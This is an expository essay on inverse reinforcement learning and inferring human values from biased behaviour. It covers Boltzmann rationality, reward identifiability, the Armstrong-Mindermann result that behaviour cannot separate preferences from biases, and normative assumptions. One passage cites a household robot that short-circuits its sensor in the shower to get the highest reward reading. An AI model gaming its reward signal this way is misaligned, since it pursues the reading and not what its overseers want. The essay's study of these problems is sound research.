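# What Value Learning Can Recover from the Behavior of Biased People

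## How values are inferred from behavior and why bias matters

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that uses people's behavior to try to infer what they want. Its best-known technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), searches for a reward function that would explain a record of behavior. A reward function describes what someone wants by assigning a number to each state or step. The person or agent whose behavior is recorded is called the demonstrator.

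To infer values from behavior, a learner (the program doing the inferring) also needs a human model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's wants turn into actions. The usual assumption is that people choose well apart from random slips. But people also make regular mistakes. For example, they stay up too late on Monday, regret it on Tuesday morning, and do it again on Tuesday night. A learner whose model includes only random slips will wrongly infer that people want the results of their regular mistakes.

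### From wants to actions and back

Suppose that at ten in the evening Nadia can either go to bed or watch another episode of a series. The *states* are the situations she can be in: the evening, a rested morning and a tired morning. Her *actions* in the evening are sleeping and watching. The *dynamics* are the rules by which actions lead from one state to the next. Here sleeping always leads to the rested morning and watching to the tired one, though dynamics can also be probabilistic. Her reward function gives 0 for sleeping, 1 for watching, 2 for a rested morning and −2 for a tired one. The example ends in the morning. A *policy* specifies which action she takes in each state, or with what probability, such as "always sleep" or "watch on half of all evenings".

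Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor, γ. We set γ to 0.5, which is unrealistically steep for a single night but keeps the arithmetic short. Sleeping is then worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and watching is worth 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, so Nadia's best policy is to sleep. These totals are called Q-values. Q(s,a) is the discounted reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on.

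Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function behind a given policy, or behind a finite record of somebody following one. They assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally.

Economists had worked on a similar problem for decades. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts. In the simplest version of this "revealed preference" approach, if a person picks X from a set that also contains Y, then X is at least as good as Y for that person. IRL extends the idea from single choices to long sequences of them, as does a branch of econometrics that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse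 Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares with IRL step by step. One of the paper's examples shows why a good summary of behavior may not be enough. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the rate, so past behavior gives little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated the preferences of Danish car buyers and used them to compute how buyers would respond to tax rates that nobody had tried.

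Taken strictly, Samuelson's definition rules out bias. If a preference is just a pattern of choices, and Nadia usually watches television, then she prefers television, and her choices can't be mistaken about what she prefers. The "mentalist" view in the philosophy of economics holds instead that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. One argument for this view is that complex choices depend on what a person believes will result from them, as well as on how she values those results. Using IRL to find out what people really want assumes the mentalist view, because it supposes that people have a reward function that their choices may not maximize.

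### Boltzmann rationality

A demonstrator who always takes the best action is a poor model of a human being, because a single late night would refute it. Most researchers therefore use Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′)), where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s.

β measures how closely the choices follow the values. At β = 0, Nadia is equally likely to choose either option. She goes to bed on 73% of evenings at β = 1, 88% at β = 2, and more than 99% at β = 5. As β grows without limit, she becomes the perfect chooser again. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this formula to the field in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) to compute a probability for every candidate reward function instead of choosing one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as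 the standard model.

A closely related model, causal entropy maximization, assumes that the demonstrator mildly prefers randomness at every step and therefore favors plans that still work after later mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a traveler who takes a direct train although a route with several changes would be slightly faster if every connection held. The two models are equivalent in Nadia's case because she has only one decision to make.

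Economists know the formula as the logit model and usually interpret it as describing a chooser who makes no errors. Nadia has considerations that an observer cannot see, such as a headache or a dull-looking episode, and each evening she picks whatever is best all things considered. Rawat and Rust point out that Ramachandran and Amir instead treat the randomness as a failure to optimize, which would make Nadia's occasional late nights mistakes rather than sensible decisions. The percentages are the same under both interpretations, but an assistant deciding whether to switch off her television would need to know which one is right.

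### Noise and bias

Suppose β = 1 and the learner is given this value. Nadia goes to bed on 73% of evenings. The natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73/0.27), is 1, which is the difference between her two Q-values. Her choices on the other 27% of evenings don't distort the estimate, because they are *noise*, meaning random error that favors no particular wrong action and averages out over many observations. The learner's estimate of the difference has a margin of error of about ±0.44 after 100 evenings and about ±0.04 after 10,000.

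The noise even helps the learner. If Nadia had gone to bed every evening, as a perfect chooser would, the learner could conclude that sleep is worth more to her than the episode, but not how much more. It can estimate the difference from how often she stays up to watch.

Suppose she now has a weakness for cliffhangers. Her reward function is unchanged, but at ten o'clock temptation adds 2 to the apparent value of watching, so she chooses as though the episode were worth 2 and sleep 1. She watches on 73% of evenings. The planner is whatever in a demonstrator turns a reward function into a policy, and hers now contains a *bias*, a systematic error that pushes her choices the same way each time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality does the same calculation as before, gets −1, and concludes that the episode is worth 1 more than sleep, when it is actually worth 1 less.

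More observation makes this error worse. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a series of choices is the product of the probabilities of each choice. Suppose an observer is weighing two hypotheses, the false one that Nadia values the episode 1 more than sleep and the alternative that she values sleep 1 more than the episode. Each episode she watches multiplies the odds in favor of the false hypothesis by about 2.7, and each early night divides them by the same number. If the odds start even, they reach 55 to 1 after she watches an episode on seven evenings out of ten, and roughly 10²⁰ to 1 after she does so on 73 out of a hundred.

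This is misspecification, a mismatch between the human model and the demonstrator's actual planner. The learner can't detect it from the record, because a different Nadia, who loves television and has no weakness for cliffhangers, would produce the same record. To prefer one account over the other, the learner needs a normative assumption, one about what counts as a mistake or as a likely goal. It can't get that assumption from behavior, especially when it assumes nothing about the planner.

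Some misspecifications do less damage. If Nadia's true β is 0.5 and the learner assumes it is 1, the learner estimates the difference at half its real size but gets the sign right. We can determine mathematically exactly how much error a human model can contain before the inferred reward becomes useless, and the amount varies considerably with the kind of error.

Rawat and Rust cite the chess program AlphaZero, which beats every human player, as evidence that people are not perfect optimizers. They are right, but these losses don't show what kind of imperfection people have, since random lapses lose games too. Rawat and Rust add that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

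### What even a perfect chooser leaves open

Even if Nadia's choices are free of temptation and noise, and the learner can watch her indefinitely, it cannot determine her reward function. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it fits whatever a perfect chooser does. Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy". They suggested preferring a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't show which reward function the demonstrator actually has.

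Two further ambiguities remain after that. One is positive scaling: multiply every reward by ten and the same policies stay best. (For a Boltzmann-rational chooser, rewards ten times larger with β ten times smaller give identical behavior.) The other is potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell analyzed in 1999 in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Assign any number Φ to each state, and add to the reward of every step the quantity

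γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

This addition gives a person reward on entering a state and takes it back on leaving. Over a whole course of events these amounts cancel, except for the one subtracted on leaving the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The addition therefore doesn't change the difference in total reward between any two policies. Conversely, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other addition of this sort can change which policy is best.

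For Nadia, let Φ be 2 for the rested morning, −2 for the tired one and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Nadia's reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Going to bed | 0 | 1 |
| Watching the episode | 1 | 0 |
| Rested morning | 2 | 0 |
| Tired morning | −2 | 0 |

The right-hand column describes a very different person, who enjoys going to bed for its own sake, gets nothing out of television and does not care how she feels in the morning. Yet the evening Q-values are 1 and 0 in both columns, so everything that follows from them is also the same. This is called partial identifiability, which means that several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well.

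On ordinary evenings the ambiguity does no harm, because sleep is the better choice under both columns. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, under each of the standard human models, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner uses the inferred reward in the environment where it observed the behavior. They also show that success is not guaranteed in other environments. Suppose Nadia's employer lets her start at noon, so she wakes up rested even if she watches the episode. Under her real reward function, watching is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and going straight to bed is still worth 1, so she should watch. A learner with the right-hand column would send her to bed. It could keep a separate entry for "watched and woke up rested", but her record contains no such night, so it would have to guess the value.

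Rawat and Rust describe a similar case in robotics, an experiment by Fu, Luo and Levine with a simulated four-legged "ant". After the researchers disabled two of its legs, the policy from an imitation method failed completely. But the ant learned a new, crawling gait using a reward function from a method designed to remove shaping terms.

### What one might hope to recover

The most ambitious aim is to recover the exact reward function. Scaling and shaping make this impossible unless the researcher fixes some of the rewards beforehand. Economists often do this by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. If that assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behavior perfectly but mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

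A learner that cannot recover the exact rewards might still recover the ranking of all policies from best to worst, which for many purposes is as good as the reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping, and moving reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

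Recovering only the best policy is a weaker goal, because it doesn't determine what someone should do when that policy is unavailable. Suppose Nadia could also read a novel. Two reward functions might both rank sleep first but differ on whether the novel or television comes second. Under either one she should sleep, but if the neighbors' party makes sleep impossible, she should read under one and watch television under the other.

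The least strict aim is a policy with bounded regret. Regret is the value lost, as measured by the true reward function, by following a given policy instead of the best one. A learner unsure which reward function is true can still look for a policy that does tolerably well under all the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, find that many existing methods instead pick one candidate arbitrarily and act on it. More cautious methods minimize the worst regret over the candidates, which requires a cap on the size of rewards, since multiplying a reward function by a million multiplies its regret by a million. Others minimize average regret, which requires choosing how much weight to give each candidate. Lazzati and Metelli show that even treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely favors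 some policies over others before the learner has seen any behavior.

### Copying a person and helping her

Some applications don't need the true reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's reward function, without finding out what that function is. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as hours slept and episodes watched. Two policies with the same expected discounted total of each feature then earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are, so the learner can match the expert's totals without knowing the weights.

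Helping is different, because a helper rarely faces the same choices as the person it helps. An assistant that controls Nadia's television has to decide whether to start the next episode automatically. The right decision depends on what she wants, so copying her policy would not help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models this as a formal game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines the payoff of both, and the robot does not know that function at the start. Route planning is a large-scale working example. Google researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps, and Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

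Bias changes which of the two approaches does better. Suppose a learner makes Nadia's choice for her each evening. If she is only noisy, copying her earns 0.73 on average, a regret of 0.27, while inferring her reward function and acting on it earns the full 1. If cliffhangers tempt her, copying earns only 0.27, a regret of 0.73. Inferring her reward function under the Boltzmann model does even worse, because the learner concludes that she wants television and puts it on every night, whereas she makes the better choice on about one evening in four. Its regret is 1, the largest possible in the example.

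## A demonstrator about whom nothing is assumed

The Boltzmann model misled the learner about Nadia because it did not account for her weakness for cliffhangers. An alternative is to give the learner no human model and have it infer from behavior both what a person wants and how she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone cannot determine both, even for a learner that knows everything the person would ever do. They also argued that the problem remains if the learner uses Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data. That argument combines proofs with a conjecture, and critics have focused on the conjecture.

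### Every reward function fits every policy

Omar buys a drink at the same café every morning, and he always picks tea over coffee. His reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. His planner p takes in a reward function and puts out a policy. If π is the policy he follows, a pair (p, R) is *compatible* with his behavior when

p(R) = π.

The learner has to choose among the compatible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming it already has the dynamics and the whole of π, including what Omar would do in situations that never arise, so observing him for longer would add no information.

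Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. For example, a reward function that gives Omar 1 for standing in the rain and −1 for anything else fits his tea drinking perfectly, provided his planner ignores it. Behavior reveals little about the planner either, since it excludes only those planners that cannot produce π from any reward function.

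A perfect chooser also leaves some ambiguity, as Nadia's shaped rewards showed, but a learner can remove much of it by watching the chooser in environments with different dynamics. More environments may not help with Omar, because the planner that ignores its input still fits even if π covers all of them.

A learner that works with probabilities meets the same obstacle. To find out how likely Omar's behavior is if his reward function is R, it has to add up over all planners:

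P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p).

The sum cannot be calculated without P(p), the probability assigned to each planner before any observation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply conclusions about what ought to be without an extra premise connecting them.

### How much a helper can lose

Suppose a machine chooses Omar's drink every morning and can assume nothing about his planner. For all it knows, his reward is 1 for tea and −1 for coffee, or the reverse. If it serves tea with probability q, it earns 2q − 1 on average if he likes tea and 1 − 2q if he likes coffee. The most it could earn is 1 in either case, so its regret is 2 − 2q if he likes tea and 2q if he likes coffee. These regrets add up to 2 for every q, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 in either case, half the regret of always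 serving the wrong drink, and no policy can guarantee less.

The same reasoning works in any environment. Negating a reward function negates the value of every policy, so a policy's regret under R plus its regret under −R equals the gap between the best and worst values any policy can have under R. For the R with the widest gap, one of the two regrets must be at least half the gap, so every policy risks at least half of the largest possible regret.

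Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved this bound for AI systems whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If the robot can assume nothing about how readings go wrong, it cannot tell whether the shower is worthless or the one place where the reading is right. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a person's actions are just as useless as evidence when the person's planner is unknown. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem for regret as a share of the attainable value. In its two-state example, the best policy alternates between the states and loses half of that value.

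All these bounds are for the worst case. A machine that assigned a 99% probability to Omar loving tea would serve tea with very little expected regret, but it could not have got that probability from watching him.

### Three explanations of a tea drinker

Most compatible pairs are too arbitrary to worry about. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three because anyone who knows π can construct them mechanically, and they call these three degenerate.

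| | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent Omar | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards are | Either |
| Greedy Omar | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward | Tea |
| Contrary Omar | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Coffee |

Greedy Omar's reward function gives 1 to whatever π prescribes in each state and 0 to everything else. This seems sensible when he is only choosing drinks, but he also gets 1 each time the real Omar leaves his umbrella behind, misreads the bill or burns his tongue. Greedy Omar never makes a mistake, so a machine acting on his behalf could not do better than he does. Contrary Omar gets −1 for everything he does, and a machine that used this model would try to reverse all of it. Indifferent Omar makes no mistakes because he has no preference between outcomes.

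Asking Omar does not help, because his answers are part of his behavior. If he says he loves tea, he could still be contrary Omar, who says what he least wants to say.

### Why a preference for short descriptions does not exclude them

A preference for simplicity does little to rule out the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived. Scientists usually dismiss contrived explanations because simpler ones are available. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16 could continue with 32 or with 7, but "keep doubling" is a shorter rule than any that leads to 7. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a description of the thing in question.

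Any program that outputs a compatible pair (p, R) can be made to output the policy π by adding the instruction "apply p to R". So the shortest program for π is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for a compatible pair.

A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For indifferent Omar, they are "set every reward to 0, and follow π regardless". For greedy Omar, they are "give a reward of 1 to the action in π and 0 to the others, then pick the action with the highest reward", which takes a short loop. Contrary Omar's pair is greedy Omar's with a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward function.

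Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and the added instructions take 200. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,200 bits. These figures are made up, but whatever the real ones are, no account of Omar, however sensible, can be shorter than a degenerate one by more than the length of the added instructions.

The minus signs cause a further problem. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then

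−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Let (p, R) be the sensible account of Omar, on which he likes tea, dislikes pain and is sometimes careless. The pair (−p, −R), on which he wants to burn his tongue but systematically fails to, fits his behavior just as well. The two descriptions differ only by two minus signs, so they are almost the same length, and length is little help in choosing between them. A machine that picked the wrong one would work against everything Omar wants.

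Boltzmann rationality has the same ambiguity. For a single choice, the probabilities stay the same if β and all the rewards change sign together. Researchers avoid the problem by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they want. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2020), agreed that without such an assumption, a perfect optimizer looks exactly like someone who does the worst possible thing under the opposite reward function. In experiments, learners with an unconstrained planner have predicted behavior well but inferred the reward badly.

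Other measures of simplicity do not remove the problem. One could count running time as well as length, which would count against greedy Omar's program because his planner has to run π once for every available action. Indifferent Omar's program would still count as simple, since it takes about as long as π itself. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the other two programs would too if the planner may read the reward function's source code, because it can then recognize the pattern and run π once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone does not exclude indifferent Omar, and limiting that of the planner alone does not exclude the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but it may not exclude an Omar who is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

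### What the proofs leave open

The length of a description depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of Omar is the single symbol 0 and every other account is very long. A description's lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as applying a planner or negating a pair add only a little length. The theorem follows almost immediately from this definition. The restriction is mild, since loops and minus signs are short in every ordinary programming language, but there is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language.

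A bigger gap is that the proofs show only that a degenerate pair is nearly as short as the shortest account, which is not enough for it to win. A learner that favors short programs typically halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. The proofs don't rule out that the sensible account is the shortest by 20 bits, in which case the learner would choose it with confidence. The negated pair is harder to dismiss, since "pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" can be equally long, and the proofs give no reason to expect the pair with the true sign to be shorter.

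To close the gap, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible account to be distinctly longer than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture and argue for it informally.

A sensible account has to specify, for every situation, how far Omar falls short of his own aims. People who have just thought of a high number tend to offer more for goods, a bias called anchoring. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay. A sensible account also has to give the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the degenerate accounts, the shortfall is either zero everywhere or the same loss at every step.

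A sensible account also includes judgments that behavior does not determine. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices in a well-known gambling puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. A description of Omar's mistakes therefore depends partly on who is judging him. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring what people want from their behavior.

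### Could simplicity be enough after all?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo answered in 2019 that none of this shows that Occam's razor is insufficient. He proposed that the sensible pair might be the simplest way to generate the policy. The shortest program for Omar's behavior would then run his actual planner on his actual reward function. Indifferent Omar, whom the learner builds from π, would contain that program plus some extra code, and so would be longer. Everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove is consistent with this.

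Kokotajlo did not think that the informal arguments refuted his hypothesis either. A sensible account of Omar is complex because Omar has a brain, he argued, but that doesn't show that any rival account is shorter. Nor does the fact that the sensible account contains more information than the policy, since every way of generating a policy includes details that the policy leaves open.

He also argued that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by laws acting on initial conditions. One could instead suppose that the universe began as an empty void and that its only law is a list of everything that happens. Or one could put the whole list into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. These theories are also easy to construct from any better one, and physicists have not finished searching for the right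 theory either.

Armstrong agreed that the formal support was much stronger for the simplicity of the degenerate pairs than for the complexity of the sensible one, but he rejected the comparison with physics. He argued that physicists with unlimited data and computing power could finish their work, whereas a value learner in the same position would know π and still have to decide how to divide it. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also have to separate laws from initial conditions to work out what would have happened if things had gone differently.

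Armstrong's best argument was an analogy with compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, complicated and largely unrelated one. The second file has to be larger. Likewise, a sensible pair yields Omar's policy and a detailed map of his mistakes, while a degenerate pair yields the policy and an almost blank map. *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, also by Armstrong, argues more briefly that biases and preferences together contain more information than behavior does. The analogy fails if there is a simple way to compute the map from the policy, and Kokotajlo objected that whether there is one was the point in dispute. Armstrong granted that such a method might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence against it.

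Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains unproved, but his own hypothesis makes a strong assumption. It requires the brain to contain something like a reward function and a planner that acts on it, since otherwise there would be no reason for the shortest program for a person's behavior to include them. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers the brain's reward function as a target for AI systems and gives reasons to doubt that people have a unique one. Psychologists widely accept that people learn values through several systems, which may use different reward functions, and reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice altogether. Kokotajlo suspected that the razor would fail for a related reason. He wrote that a good theory of the brain will probably have many components, and that people will have to argue about which of them a machine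 should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) even uses Occam's razor to argue against preferences. On this theory, people complete patterns they have learned from their society, and acting rationally is one learned script among many. Its proponents consider it simpler because it doesn't need a utility function for each context. The theory resembles the case of indifferent Omar but is more plausible, and if it is right, the simplest account of human behavior has no reward function for a learner to find. The paper also objects that a person who moves from rock to electronic music violates IRL's assumption of stable preferences. This objection is weaker, because Armstrong and Mindermann can include a person's whole history in the state. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that researchers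 should stop treating preferences as the basis of alignment.

### Why better prediction does not help

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without theorems. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This is the easy version of the problem because data and computation are unlimited, yet Christiano considers it wide open.

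Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a city planner only enables a machine to plan as she does, mistakes included. To do better, the machine has to know which parts of her behavior to drop. A model of her mistakes would identify those parts, so he calls the error model "the main affair". Machine learning researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that doesn't help them choose an error model, because every division of her behavior into aims and errors that reproduces the behavior is equally accurate.

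Brain science may not help either. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer to the question of what the human brain optimizes is something like reproductive success, which is not what people want a machine to learn from their behavior. He expects a full description of human error to be about as hard to write as a full description of human behavior, and he thinks cognitive science may eventually show that the question has no definite answer.

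He does accept that simple error models work in narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. The success of IRL in Google Maps fits this. He doubts that they work in tasks such as designing a city or running a company, where the consequences of a decision spread far beyond any simple setting.

### Normative assumptions

If behavior and simplicity are not enough, the learner needs an assumption that favors some compatible pairs over others, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Assuming that β is positive is a very weak example. Assuming full Boltzmann rationality is a strong one, and it is false of Nadia. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for assumptions that are weak enough to be true but strong enough to let the learner infer the rest from data.

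Armstrong has proposed several. In *Normative assumptions* he starts from regret. When Omar says "I shouldn't have had that third cup", the learner could take this as accurate and count the third cup as a mistake. It could also trust everything else people say about their values, but people lie and mislead themselves. Hiring others to label the lies leaves the same problem, because the labelers are biased too.

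Armstrong suggests training AI systems to recognize the main human emotions and narratives before they interpret what people say, so that they can judge which differences between situations should matter. Nobody thinks he is irrational for preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch. Anchoring does seem irrational, and he uses three variants of it to show why. In the usual experiment, a random number changes what people will pay. In the second version, the seller insults or compliments the buyer, and in the third, the whole exchange is broadcast to the world. Even if the price changed by the same amount in all three, Armstrong would call the change a bias after a random number, perfectly rational after a public insult, and something in between after a private one. This is because the stories people tell about what they care about include insults and reputation but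 not random numbers. He concedes that different people and cultures would distinguish bias from rational behavior differently.

A learner could also look inside the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls. Only four tens could beat her, but her opponent, Bob, is betting very confidently. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his manner that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, a learner could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether she called when those chances were good or bad. This only works if a variable named "probability of winning"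 really represents that probability, and nobody has labeled the variables in a human brain.

Many researchers supply the missing assumption by specifying the planner. *More Than Irrational* (2025), for instance, models people as choosing rationally with imperfect memory, and infers the details of their memory from their behavior. The paper describes the memory model in its experiments as probably too simple for realistically sophisticated agents, and it assumes that both the person and the learner know the dynamics. The approach belongs to a tradition that explains biases as the best use of limited mental resources. Armstrong and Mindermann had already objected that a general version would be extremely hard to build and would assume that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

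A learner's assumptions also determine whether it interprets varying choices as noise. Suppose Leila cares about taste and health but has no fixed way of trading one off against the other. Coffee is tastier and tea is healthier. Each time she chooses, she weighs taste and health a little differently, so she sometimes picks coffee and sometimes tea. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows mathematically that a fully rational person in her position looks like someone with a single utility function who makes random errors. A learner that interprets her choices as noisy will infer a firm ranking that she does not have.

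### How people judge one another

People infer each other's wants all the time, and the people they judge often agree with the result. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong argues that this is not a counterexample to the theorem, because people succeed by sharing assumptions. Evolution has given them similar mental machinery for working out what others want, and they also use it on themselves, so Omar's friends reach roughly the same conclusions about him as he does. This machinery evolved together with people's ability to predict each other, which is why the conclusions also help with prediction.

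It works less well in unfamiliar situations and across cultures. It also enters software without anyone noticing. A programmer who builds a clickbait detector has to label articles that people will click on but don't really want to read. Behavior alone does not determine those labels, so the programmer's own judgments go into the system. Armstrong doesn't object to this, but warns that such a system will probably do badly on cases unlike the ones the programmers had in mind.

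In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, he accepts a surprising consequence of his account. He writes that "agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. In his view, a superintelligent AI that had studied every video feed and all of social science could conclude that humans are fully rational without being wrong. Mentalists, who hold that preferences are states of mind, have reason to disagree. One reader of *Is my result wrong* compared values to the files on a computer. Files are a good approximate description of what the machine does, even though a physicist could simulate every particle in it without mentioning them and a version of the theorem would then show that they don't exist. Perhaps values describe people in the same way, but the learner would still need to know what to count as a value.

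Stuart Russell, one of the founders of IRL, accepts the logic of the theorem but is not troubled by it. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast: Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he said it is logically possible that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game, planned so badly that he kept finding the best moves, and looked delighted at winning because he also failed at looking unhappy. Russell thinks the word "preference" loses its meaning if we interpret behavior this way. If someone always resigned when he could checkmate in one move, it would make no sense to say that he wanted to win. Russell proposes assuming "minimal rationality", which means that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the bill. A learner can start from such cases and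 work back to harder ones.

This is a normative assumption, and Russell said that his disagreement with Armstrong might be a matter of emphasis. The assumption is a good one, because it excludes contrary Omar and relies on people's choices only where they deserve trust. But someone still has to decide which choices are obvious, and that depends on context. In *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, Armstrong recalls playing chess against his young daughter. He sometimes played badly and tried to lose, to encourage her, but won anyway because she missed the opening he had left.

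Armstrong suggests that language models can supply the context, since they are trained on a great deal of text in which people explain each other's behavior. He gave GPT-3, now a very old model, a scenario in which Kasparov made a second-best queen move against the computer Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

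Armstrong adds the caveat that such a model works with descriptions. An AI system could write well about human flourishing even if its concepts of "human" and "flourishing" differed from people's. It would also have to extend these concepts to situations that nobody has yet described, a problem he calls concept extrapolation and discusses in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). A reader of his post repeated the chess test and got the same answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, but the original version's answers varied widely and were unhelpful. Some of the normative assumptions in the sensible answers may therefore have come from the people who gave the feedback, and from OpenAI's choice of those people.

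## A demonstrator who overvalues the near future

When a researcher cannot tell from behavior alone which choices reflect what a person wants and which reflect her errors, the researcher can specify the error in advance. Present bias is a natural error to start with, because economists and psychologists have studied it for decades and describe it with short formulas. A present-biased person gives extra weight to whatever is about to happen. For example, she may plan to see the dentist next month, then cancel when the time comes.

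A learner given the right discounting formula avoids some of the errors a standard learner makes about people who overvalue the near future. But it still can't work out what would be best for them without some information about their rewards. Economists who have measured present bias in real people get this information from assumptions, and their estimates depend on those assumptions.

### Discounting and changes of mind

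A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward that arrives t steps from now, with d(0) = 1. Most IRL research assumes that this function is exponential, and an exponential function gave Nadia's mornings half weight.

| Discounting | Weight after t steps | Example | Weights at 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γᵗ | γ = 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | k = 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 |
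| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 at t = 0, then bδᵗ | b = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 1, 0.45, 0.41, 0.36 |
| Short-horizon planning | 1 up to n steps, then 0 | n = 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

Hyperbolic weights fall quickly at first and slowly later. The quasi-hyperbolic formula approximates this with a single extra drop between the present and all later times. Economists call the size of that drop β, but we write b because we already use β for how closely choices follow values. Short-horizon planners ignore anything more than n steps ahead, and researchers have often used simulated planners of this kind to test value learners.

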